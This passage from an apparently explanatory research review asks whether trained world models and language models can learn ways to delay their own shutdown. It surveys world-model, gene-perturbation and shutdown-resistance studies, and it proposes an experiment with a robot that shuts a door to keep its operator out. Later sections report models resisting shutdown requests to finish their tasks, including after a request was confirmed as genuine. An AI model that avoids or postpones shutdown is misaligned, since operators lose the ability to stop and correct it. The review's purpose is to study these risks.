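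Gupta and colleagues then chose records on which the agent had a large error, or on which several networks gave different estimates of how much better one action was than the others. With this active sampling, agents that saw the tile learned about as fast as an agent trained without the tile, although results for the error-based version varied between runs. In a maze game, the data had 6,000 episodes with the goal in one corner and 200 with the goal elsewhere. Active sampling matched random sampling's best score in half the training steps. In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action printed on the screen, active sampling raised the final reward by about 40%.

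When Gupta and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games, the confusion appeared in only a few. Active sampling can choose only among existing records. If the robot never covered the light in training, the developer has to add runs in which it does, which requires suspecting the light beforehand. Masking the light from the model's input instead also requires knowing which cue to remove, and the head may then rely on another cue, such as the sight of the operator in the corridor.

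## Experiments on actions missing from the training data

*AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a model trained on demonstrations can reach zero error while ignoring the action it receives as input. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, the model can predict the result of that action, whatever action it is given. A robot that always left the door open could end up with such a model. The model would forecast a hazard of 0.1 for a shut door, as M0 does, though no part of it would correspond to a remote switch.

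Several recent experiments test trained models on actions missing from their training data. Most involve robot arms and sliding blocks, and none involves shutdown.

### Adding alternative actions from a simulator

Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, measured what a small world model gains from data about actions that the demonstrators did not take. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Pandya had 206 recorded demonstrations and used 164 for training. One version of the model learned from demonstrations alone, and the other from an equal mixture of demonstrations and simulated alternatives, called branches. Pandya made 6,013 branches, each by taking a recorded state, adding random noise to the next eight recorded actions, and running the simulator. In each of 15 training runs, both versions started from the same weights and received the same number of updates.

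The two versions were about equally accurate on recorded actions, with errors of 0.011 and 0.012 on test demonstrations. On random actions, the version with branches was much more accurate. Its error in predicting the block's state after ten steps was 0.007, compared with 0.025 for the version without branches. The version without branches did slightly worse than assuming that the agent did nothing, which gave an error of 0.023.

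Pandya also had both versions rank the same 256 candidate plans in each of 1,911 situations, and compared the rankings with the plans' true costs in the simulator. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true costs, was 0.49 without branches and 0.80 with them. So the model had learned something from the demonstrations alone about actions nobody took, but not enough to plan with. Coverage is the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode. Without branches, it was 43.8% when the planner restarted each search from the policy's latest proposal, while the same network's policy reached 72.1% without planning. With branches, restarted search reached 78.4%.

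Even then, the planner's coverage was no higher than the 78.3% reached by a separate network that only imitated the demonstrators. The planner also overestimated its progress, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels for the plans it chose when the actual average was 1.2.

A smaller study by Pandya used a simulated arm that opens a door. Every demonstration was about opening the door, since that was the task, and the alternatives came from adding noise to an expert's movements. The extra data reduced the average loss from picking the wrong plan by about 41% and raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%. Imitation without planning succeeded in 98.6% of trials.

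Branches could undermine training with an untried lever. Pandya used them only to train predictions, and never trained the policy to copy their actions. Suppose a developer improved the robot's model in the same way, and some branches shut the door. The robot itself would never have shut it, so the no-gradient argument would still apply, but the model would now have data about the door. If the door works, the robot survives an eight-step branch with probability 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85 when the door is shut and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 when it is open. A few dozen branches would usually reveal the difference. A developer who only wanted better planning could therefore teach the model how to delay shutdown.

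### Training a model to tell actions apart

*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model learns but not the data it learns from. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a model that always predicts no change has a small error, even though it predicts the same result for every action. The model in *AD-WM* predicts only the change from the current internal state to the next. An additional loss trains it to make predictions from which a second network can infer the action, given the current state and the predicted next state.

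In the main test, a simulated arm had to move a cube to match a goal image, from difficult starts in which the gripper wasn't touching the cube. The baseline, LeWM, had the same data and planner. Qiu and colleagues also gave each model 300 candidate action sequences in each of 64 situations and ran all of them in the simulator. The candidates were the expert's actions, the same actions negated, the same actions in reverse order, no movement, and 296 perturbations of varying size.

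| Model | Error on recorded actions (× 1,000) | Rank correlation over all candidates | Regret among the top 30 | Success from difficult starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 2.72 | 0.460 | 0.074 | 3.7% |
| Predicts changes only | 3.61 | 0.469 | 0.046 | 34.7% |
| AD-WM | 4.27 | 0.448 | 0.029 | 52.0% |

The model with the lowest error on recorded actions had by far the lowest success rate, though the errors are not strictly comparable because each is measured in that model's own internal representation. Rank correlation over all 300 candidates didn't predict success either, which differs from Pandya's result. A planner uses only the top of the ranking, and regret, which measures the top, tracked success closely. Regret here is the gap in true cost between the best of the 30 candidates the model ranks highest and the best of all 300, as a share of the range of costs.

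AD-WM beat LeWM in four of five simulated environments. In the fifth, it had a success rate of 92%, compared with 94% for LeWM. On a real robot arm, the new training method succeeded in 32 of 45 trials of picking up and placing objects, compared with 19 for another baseline.

This approach cannot show what an untried door does. The extra loss makes the model preserve differences between actions in the data. If the model recorded only the door's position, another network could still recover the action, no matter what hazard the model predicted behind the shut door.

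### Counterfactual collapse

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, give the underlying failure a name. "Counterfactual collapse" occurs when a model predicts plausible futures but doesn't distinguish actions that have different consequences. Let Φ(h, α) be the model's internal summary after it imagines the action sequence α following the history h, and let y(h, α) be the true outcome. The model has collapsed two sequences α and α′ if

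distance(Φ(h, α), Φ(h, α′)) ≈ 0, although y(h, α) and y(h, α′) are far apart.

This error is easy to make with a working door, because the robot's work may look the same as before for several steps after it shuts the door. The large difference appears only when the operator comes.

Zhou and Zhang measure separability, which is the chance that two action sequences with different outcomes are further apart in the model's internal representation than two with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained a model to represent imagined futures with different outcomes further apart, particularly futures that looked alike. They tested it on pushing a partly hidden object, navigating a maze with repetitive corridors, and a kitchen task in which early actions determine whether later ones are possible.

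On the pushing task, separability rose from 0.71 for the strongest of five other models to 0.84, and success rose from 65.1% to 74.6%. In the maze, separability rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and success from 67.3% to 78.9%. None of the five other models was trained for separability, but across them separability and success had a correlation of at least 0.94 on both tasks, based on only five data points per task.

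The comparison is not quite fair, because only the new model was trained with outcome labels from the simulator. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not run a control with the same labels. Some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from how the model used it.

### Comparing two futures from the same state

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) compared a new model with a control trained on the same data. To produce the data, they saved the complete state of a simulator and ran it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Both runs used the same random numbers, so any difference between them came from the action. The new model trained on this difference, while the control trained on the two runs as separate examples.

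On the block-pushing task, they fine-tuned an existing model with 10,000 such pairs. Its error in predicting an action's effect was 28.4% lower than the control's, but only 11.2% lower on new pairs whose actions followed the expert's usual distribution. When they translated the predictions into physical movement, the model's error was 3% higher than the control's on the new pairs in which the block moved. Training instead on natural action sequences lowered the corresponding physical error by 13.5% on new natural episodes. The benefit depended on whether the test actions resembled the training actions.

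In another simulator, Resani and Shi changed the mass and friction of a block after training. Models trained from scratch on differences had about 20% less error on effects than the control, but 51 to 53% more error on ordinary predictions. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided most of that increase and still reduced the error on effects by about 13%.

Another experiment used an artificial system in which the researchers knew which object each action affected. One model had to select a single variable through which the action entered the system, and it selected an irrelevant one in every test case, even after training on differences. When training also indicated which object had responded first, the model selected the correct variable in 99.95% of cases. A model can therefore forecast well overall and still be wrong about what an action affects, much like the termination head that relied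 on a warning light.

A few pairs of simulator runs would be enough to tell M0 from M1. Each pair uses the same random numbers, with the robot's door open in one run and shut in the other, so the operator sets out at the same step in both. In M1, the operator's visit ends the run if the door is open but usually fails if it is shut. In M0, both runs end at the same step. This comparison requires someone to shut the door in the simulator.

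### How far these tests are from a lever

Low error on recorded actions therefore doesn't show that a model can tell actions apart. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) recommends testing world models on held-out substitutions of one action for another and on interventions on objects. For the robot, that means comparing the model's forecasts with the door open and with it shut.

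But the experiments above mostly test small departures from familiar behaviour. Pandya's random test actions moved the same pusher over the same table, by at most 40% of the largest permitted movement along each axis. Qiu and colleagues perturbed an expert's commands. Half of Zhou and Zhang's alternative sequences came from the agent's own policy, and the rest were random or came from stored experience. If an agent leaves the door alone, a small change to its behaviour won't make it use the door.

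A robot that controls its arm directly might shut a door through a series of ordinary movements, each of which its model can predict. Random noise would still rarely produce the whole series. Suppose shutting the door takes eight pushes in a row in the right direction, and a random movement goes that way one time in four. Then about one in 65,536 eight-step branches would shut the door, and a set as large as Pandya's would have about a 9% chance of containing any such branch. Better predictions of arm movements also wouldn't help the model predict how a shut door affects the operator.

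### New places, new combinations and new physics

*AnyGoal* distinguishes recombining familiar factors from extrapolating to unfamiliar ones. A model that ignores the action will fail on new combinations of a familiar situation and a familiar action if the action affects the outcome. Planning requires at least success on these combinations, but that doesn't ensure success with an unfamiliar action.

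World models can sometimes predict the effects of familiar actions in new places. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that can learn from video with or without records of the actions. In one test, the researchers withheld the action records for parts of the simulated world. On two measures of image quality, the model scored 76% and 80% as high as a model trained with all the actions. This is relevant to the observed lever, where a model has to combine what it learned from watching with what it learned from acting. However, the test measured how closely predicted images matched real ones, not whether the model predicted a delayed consequence.

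Video models can also imitate an unfamiliar action after a demonstration. *ShadowDancer* (2026) tested this with a game character and a two-handed sword that were absent from training. The researchers recorded the character walking, turning and swinging the sword on one map, and the model used those clips to reproduce the movements on another map. The model needed the clips first, and it copied the motion they showed, so a model that can show a robot shutting a door may still predict poorly whether the operator gets in.

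Evidence for new combinations of actions is weaker. *UniAction* (2026) presents three long generated videos that combine hand poses, robot poses, forces and camera movements, although each training example contained only one of these. The videos show that the model accepts such combinations, but they don't measure how often its predictions are correct.

*DWM* (2026) tests a model in changed surroundings, but with familiar actions. The model separates the effects of the agent's actions from changes that would happen anyway. It was trained on a block-pushing task with one setting of gravity, then used for planning under two others. It succeeded in 44.0% of trials, compared with 30.0% for LeWM, so neither model was reliable under the new gravity. Separating the two kinds of change might still help the robot distinguish visits it caused from other visits.

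Object-based models should have an advantage because they can reuse what they have learned about one object when another changes. An early example is *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which represents each object separately and penalises unnecessary connections between objects, so its predictions for one object depend on few others. In two simulated environments where the true causal connections were known, SPARTAN's connections matched them much more closely than those of an ordinary transformer, the standard network for such models.

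SPARTAN was trained on several versions of each environment with altered dynamics, such as a ball that slows down halfway, and learned a short code for each alteration. In a new environment, it searched for a code that fitted five recorded trajectories and kept the rest of the model fixed. Lei and colleagues tested it on new combinations of known alterations in a version of Pong, and on scenes with a different number of objects in a physics game. SPARTAN had lower error than the other models in both tests.

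The test shows fast adaptation, since SPARTAN received five trajectories from the new environment before its predictions were tested. The equivalent for the robot would be five runs behind a shut door. Lei and colleagues also warn that completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, may have no matching code. A model whose training never included a change to the timing of shutdown might likewise have no code for a lever that changes it, even after seeing the lever work.

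### Predicting gene perturbations nobody performed

The largest comparable tests come from biology. Researchers can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. There are too many combinations of genes to try, so they want models to predict the results of experiments nobody has done. Unlike the robot studies, these tests routinely leave whole interventions out of the training data.

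*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. Five were foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, in this case from single cells. In the experiment on pairs of genes, the training data contained the effects of changing 100 genes one at a time and 62 pairs together. The test used another 62 pairs and was repeated with five random splits.

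One baseline added the effects of the two single-gene changes, and every deep model had a substantially larger error. Adding misses interactions, where changing both genes has an effect that differs from the sum, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested for these separately. None of the deep models detected interactions better than a rule that always predicted no change from untreated cells. They rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and when they did, they were right even less often. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted the same value whatever the perturbation, as a world model that ignored actions would.

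For single genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, the simplest rival predicted the average result of the perturbations that were there. Another was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b.

Y holds the measured activity of each gene under each perturbation. G describes each gene with a short list of numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, W is fitted to the data, and b is the average. The linear model predicts the effect of a new perturbation from its description in P. None of the deep models consistently beat either the average or this linear model.

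One version of the linear model, which took its descriptions of the perturbations from experiments on another type of cell, did consistently perform best. Pretraining on a large atlas of cells helped only slightly, whereas perturbation data helped a good deal. The corresponding case for the robot is the observed lever. Records of how shutting a door affected other robots' operators should help more than any amount of video of rooms where nobody touched the door.

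The average effect is a useful baseline for the robot too. If the robot could not influence termination in training, its actions had an average effect of zero on the hazard, so a network that falls back on that average would predict a hazard of 0.1 behind an untried door. It is unknown whether world models fall back in this way, and the biological result is only a hint that they might.

Other groups reached similar conclusions about genes. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found a simple method that beat the leading deep models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). *Systema* reports that averages over perturbed cells did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

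Results published in 2026 are more mixed. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 measures. For single perturbations absent from training, predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation above 0.95 on most datasets, but a model can score well on this measure by describing an untreated cell, because most of a cell's activity is the same with or without the perturbation. Most models did poorly when tested only on the genes that changed. PerturbNet did clearly better, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the genes it predicted would change and those that did. For combinations of two perturbations, simple additive and linear methods still often did best when the training data included at least one of the two.

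Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effect of a known perturbation on a new type of cell, and no method did so consistently. Success didn't depend only on how similar the cell types were initially, since two types can respond alike or differently to the same perturbation whether or not they start out similar. Likewise, an action may have a different effect in a room that looks just like the training room if an operator there has a key.

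Specialists still disagree about how good the foundation models are. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that simple models do better on many benchmarks, but that newer benchmarks include measures on which foundation models do better, and it leaves the question open. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports results in favour of a simple method on four datasets, but the transfer it tests is easier because the stimulus is known and only the group of cells is new.

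### An experiment with a withheld lever

None of these experiments left a way to delay termination out of the training data and then tested what the model predicted for it. There may be no published experiment that does this, although simulators and existing world models make such an experiment feasible.

The robot's room would suit this experiment. During training, the simulator would prevent the robot from shutting its own door but let it vary its other actions freely. After training, the researchers would freeze the model, start it from situations that are identical except for whether the door is open or shut, and compare the forecast hazards over the next 20 steps. For a model like MuZero, which has no termination output, they would compare predicted reward instead.

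M0 and M1 produce the same training data here, so the experiment couldn't score a forecast for the shut door as right or wrong. It could show which forecast networks make and what in the data changes it. The most informative comparison would vary two things. In some versions, shut doors in other rooms stop visitors four times in five, and in others every visitor has a key. In some versions, the operator's arrival ends the run, and in others a timer does, with the operator's visits as frequent as before. A network that combines these mechanisms would make different forecasts from one that assumes a new action has no effect:

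| Shut doors in other rooms | What ends a run | Forecast if the model combines mechanisms | Forecast if it assumes no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop four visitors in five | The operator's arrival | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Stop four visitors in five | A timer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stop nobody | The operator's arrival | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stop nobody | A timer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the forecast fell only in the top row, that would be good evidence of combination. If it also fell with the timer, the model might have learned that shut doors go with fewer visits and wrongly connected visits with shutdown. If it fell in every row, the cause could be how the network happens to represent an unfamiliar image.

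Two controls would help to interpret a forecast of 0.1. The first would train the same kind of network on runs in which the robot did shut a working door. If the network still forecast 0.1, the design couldn't represent this way to delay shutdown, and its failure when door-shutting was withheld from training would be weak evidence about generalisation. The second would make the untried action shutting a cupboard that nobody uses as an entrance. A model that forecast a lower hazard for the cupboard as well would be responding to novelty, or to anything that looks like a door.

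The researchers would need to train many networks, because a forecast that the data don't determine can vary with a network's starting weights. Averaging the forecasts could hide this variation. If half the networks forecast a hazard of 0.02 and half forecast 0.18, the average would be 0.1, the same as if shutting the door had no effect. Reporting the share of networks that forecast a hazard below 1/11, the threshold below which shutting the door is worthwhile, would be more useful.

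Further versions could make the test progressively less like training. In training, the robot might have pushed its door halfway but never shut it, shut other doors but not its own, or never encountered a door. The same design would work for an observed lever, or for a disconnected one if the simulator removed the second entrance after training.

These experiments require knowing what the training data contain, which is easy for a network trained from scratch in a simulator. If a model was pretrained on internet video or text, that data almost certainly included shut doors and people who couldn't get past them, so leaving the door out of its training as a robot would not remove the idea from its training data.

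## Language models, which know of levers from text

A language model is trained on many accounts of people locking doors against visitors, disabling machines and persuading others to give them more time. For such a model, most ways of delaying shutdown are observed levers, meaning that its training data describe people using them, even if the model has never used them itself.

Zhu explains how a model trained only to predict the next word can learn the effects of actions from text. The model practices different kinds of prediction depending on what it has just read. If it continues "She locked the door, so the bailiff" with "went away", it is predicting the result of an action. If it continues "The bailiff was at the gate, so she" with "locked the door", it is predicting what someone would do. This training involves no reward and no actions by the model, so the no-gradient argument doesn't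 limit what the model can learn from it.

A language model can also learn from text to overestimate how often a shut door works, because writers tend to mention the door when it makes a difference. Suppose shut doors stop four visitors in five, and writers mention every door that stopped someone but only a quarter of those that didn't. In the text, shut doors then stop 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 16 visitors in 17. A model that used this rate without correcting it would forecast a hazard of about 0.006 behind the robot's door, when the hazard behind a working door is 0.02.

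### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A learner can avoid some of the errors in other people's records by using the records to learn a strategy instead of a fact. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that agents can learn from recordings how to run an experiment, then run their own in new situations. Follow-up experiments showed that this works only if the agent can act, not just observe, at test time.

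The main experiment had five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed between episodes. An expert changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then made whichever change would best increase a target variable. The agent trained only by copying the expert's recorded actions. In every recording, changing D had no effect on E, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent discovered this by experimenting, and earned close to the highest possible reward when told to maximise E. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

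D resembles the robot's disconnected door. The recordings included many changes to D that had no effect on E, but the agent still tested D again and used it once it worked. So if an agent has also learned to test things, a developer can't rely on training with disconnected levers to teach it that those levers are useless everywhere.

A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen the expert do so with that set. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could apply experimental strategies to new cases after a prompt with a few examples and explanations. Explanations also helped the other agents, which could then generalise correctly even from recordings in which the right and wrong causes always occurred together.

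Shutdown is harder to experiment on than these variables, which the agent could read immediately after each change. If the robot shuts its door and starts from even odds that the door works, it has to survive about 27 steps before those odds reach 10 to 1. If the door doesn't work, the robot has a 6% chance of lasting that long. But a robot that has learned to copy experimenters may shut the door whether or not the test is worthwhile.

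### Facts that no document states

A developer might try to remove ways of delaying shutdown from the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can work out a deleted fact from hints that remain in other documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers something from many training documents and later uses it without any of them in its prompt.

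In one test, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on distances, all at least 2,000 km, between known cities and five places identified only by numbers. One of the places was Paris, but no training document identified it. When asked which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

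A test with coins is closer to the robot's problem, because the models had to estimate a coin's bias from training documents that each showed individual flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The models' accuracy was low in absolute terms. But for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4, the probability the model gave to the 80% answer was enough to tell which coin it had trained on. Hazards of 0.1 and 0.02 are easier to tell apart, and about 52 recorded steps behind shut doors are enough to keep the chance of error below 10%, whichever hazard is true.

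The models were worse at combining what they had inferred. They could write out most of the simple arithmetic functions they had learned from pairs of inputs and outputs, but when applying one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. This matters because predicting the effect of an unfamiliar door means combining facts about doors with facts about operators. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that safety-relevant cases would require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now several generations old.

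*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several other inferences of this kind found in later work. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, though nothing in the fine-tuning data stated this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, if other training examples confirm the reliable ones. A model might therefore learn more about what keeps an operator out from a maintenance manual than from a thriller.

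Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly fail at what rats did in the experiments that gave the paper its title. The rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water, but when they needed them later, they went straight to the right places. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often can't say who Y's child is, although it can if the sentence is in its prompt.

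They put the point more formally. Let x be an input, such as a document, and t the task the network trained on with x. The network generally will not learn the answer for x on a different task t′, even if it has learned t′ from other examples and could answer correctly when given x. For the robot, x might be a log in which another robot shuts its door and runs for 50 steps. A model trained on the log to predict that robot's next movement may later be unable to use the log to work out how to run for longer.

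As a remedy, they tested a memory that retrieves the relevant past record and puts it back in the prompt. The retrieval was idealised, so it always found the right record, and it improved performance on many of the tasks. An agent that can search old logs or the web may therefore be able to use a lever it couldn't have recalled from training alone.

Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks, where GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. But the model had to answer without reasoning in writing, and most of those tasks required it to combine many small pieces of evidence. Reversing a family relation, by contrast, requires using a single fact in a new way. A shutdown lever can require both abilities, since the model must estimate how well a door works from many cases and then apply that estimate to its own run.

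### Video without a record of the actions

Video also shows people and robots shutting doors, but usually without a record of the motor commands. Zhu describes passive video as complementary to robot data with labelled actions, and defines an inverse dynamics model as one that predicts which action led from one observation to the next. Without labels, a network can learn a short code for the change between two frames, called a latent action, that predicts the second frame when combined with the first. A smaller set of labelled robot data can then link these codes to commands the robot can carry out.

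A robot that has never shut a door could learn this way, from video, what shutting one looks like and what happens next. But the codes don't identify what caused a change, so a door that blows shut may get the same code as one that somebody pushes shut.

This could produce a false lever. The operator's appearance in the doorway is also a change between frames, so the network may encode it as an action. A planner that could choose any code would then choose one in which the operator never appears and predict no shutdown, even though none of the robot's movements would keep the operator away. Linking the codes to real commands should remove the error, but only if the labelled data include visits by the operator that the robot's movements didn't cause.

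Each code also covers a single step, but a shut door affects the chance of shutdown for the rest of the run. Many clips end because someone stopped filming, so they contain no evidence about when the robot was switched off.

### Choosing between options that a prompt describes

Most shutdown tests of language models give the model part of what the robot would have to predict. Cullen and colleagues gave their models the most, in prompts that set out the available options. They trained the models to be neutral about when shutdown happens. In the first version of the paper, a typical prompt described a grid with two coins and a button that gave more time to reach the more valuable one. In the updated version, each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a choice between shorter and longer trajectories. Both versions let the model choose a trajectory's length, so neither is an example of uninfluenceable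 termination.

The updated version then tested the models on 500 prompts of a different kind. One option left the chances of shutdown unchanged. Another made early shutdown less likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score for a trajectory of any given length. A working door gives the robot the same choice. Shutting it raises the expected total from 10 to 49, but a robot that runs for exactly 20 steps ends up with 19 instead of 20.

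| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The comparison is with the same models before neutrality training, not with models fine-tuned on similar prompts for an ordinary reward, so some of the fall could come from fine-tuning in general. Three sets of control prompts make this less likely for Qwen. After training, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score for every length, was close to indifferent when it carried no penalty, and weakly avoided it when it was worse in every respect. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so carried no penalty or was better in every respect, so its training had a broader effect than intended.

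The results before training are more relevant here. The costly option's only advantage is that it makes longer runs more likely, so a model that reliably chose it would have to be using the prompt's information about shutdown. But the averages of 0.62 and 0.42 are not far from the 0.5 expected from a random choice between two options, so alone they are weak evidence that the models used that information. On simpler prompts, where each option had a fixed length, the mean probability of choosing a longer trajectory was 0.995 for untrained Qwen and 0.789 for untrained Llama. The models did not need to predict how an action would change the chance of shutdown in any of these cases, because that information was in the prompt.

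### When the model has to find the lever itself

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a harder test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

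None of the instructions that Thorstad describes gave the models a way to keep running. The models resisted so often that they must have connected some action of their own with avoiding shutdown. This is better evidence that a language model can represent a lever than the multiple-choice prompts are, although the warning told the models what would trigger the shutdown.

An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction also covered shutdowns that interrupted the task, and to 2% when it gave shutdown priority over everything else.

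In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would trigger the shutdown.

| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
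| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task was finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each. The measure counted a model as non-compliant even if it only briefly did something else first, so Gemini, at 7% compliance, didn't necessarily resist in the other 93% of runs. A model that complied in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings. They found the clarified instructions from a follow-up by Schlatter's organisation, Palisade Research, less effective than their own.

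They conclude that the models resisted because their instructions to finish the task and to allow shutdown conflicted. They think the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference. Gemini also seemed unsure whether the shutdown was real. The possibility that the message was part of the puzzle came up in its written reasoning in 33% of non-compliant runs, and in 89% when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance.

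One commenter on the post suggested instead that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives more weight to clear instructions against it. Instructions could then suppress each unwanted behaviour separately without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the post's authors replied that the model needs to reason only about its current task, and that the results can be explained without a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself. The commenter doubted that such reasoning is different from a general tendency, since a model that thought harder would find that the same reasoning applies to many tasks.

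The two sides disagree about the model's motive, but both accept that it could predict that shutdown would interrupt the task and that it could act to avoid this. Clearer instructions change what the model should prioritize, but they don't remove its ability to predict the effects of an action. So perfect compliance under those instructions isn't evidence that the model no longer represents a way to delay shutdown.

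Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. But he denies that Schlatter and colleagues' results give much reason to expect resistance when a model's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he gives four reasons. The task involved no significant harm. It was one study of one task. The problem was largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky. Clearer instructions removed the effect in Google DeepMind's experiments.

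These are good reasons for caution about catastrophe, but weaker reasons to doubt that models can represent a lever, since a harmless task is enough to show that they can. Grok 4 stands out only when the instructions tell models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often. Thorstad also suggests that models complied when told they were being shut down to make way for a better system. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that warning to raise the stakes, and they kept the clear instructions that had already produced full compliance, so their experiment can't show whether giving a reason helps.

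### Shutdown requests during other work

The models in those experiments date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* tests newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The researchers take a record of an agent's work, cut it off partway and insert a shutdown request. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. Before choosing, it can ask the system to check that the request came from the trusted operator.

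The tests used bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and recorded sessions with real developers from SWE-chat. Seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in the record gave 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Smaller runs on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, with 300 responses per model and source, removed the option to check the request.

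| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
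| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

An agent can be right to refuse an unverified shutdown request, because someone may have planted it. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. But doubt about the source doesn't explain all non-compliance, since 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine.

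Some failures to comply don't involve a lever. Only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used the option to postpone or refuse. Most of the others issued another command for the task. A model that keeps working may not have predicted anything about shutdown.

The models' stated reasons are more informative. A separate model labelled between 26% and 34% of non-compliant responses, depending on the source, as saying that the task came first or was nearly finished. These responses at least connect continuing with finishing the work. But another 52% on SWE-bench gave no reason, and *ShutdownMod* warns that the labels don't establish the underlying motive.

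If a model valued each extra step equally, as the robot does, it would have as much reason to avoid shutdown early in its work as late. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the request came near the start of the record to 1.2% when it came near the end. Claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common. This pattern fits a preference for finishing the task better than a preference for longer runs. The other two sources didn't show this rise. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because its responses showed less suspicion of the requests.

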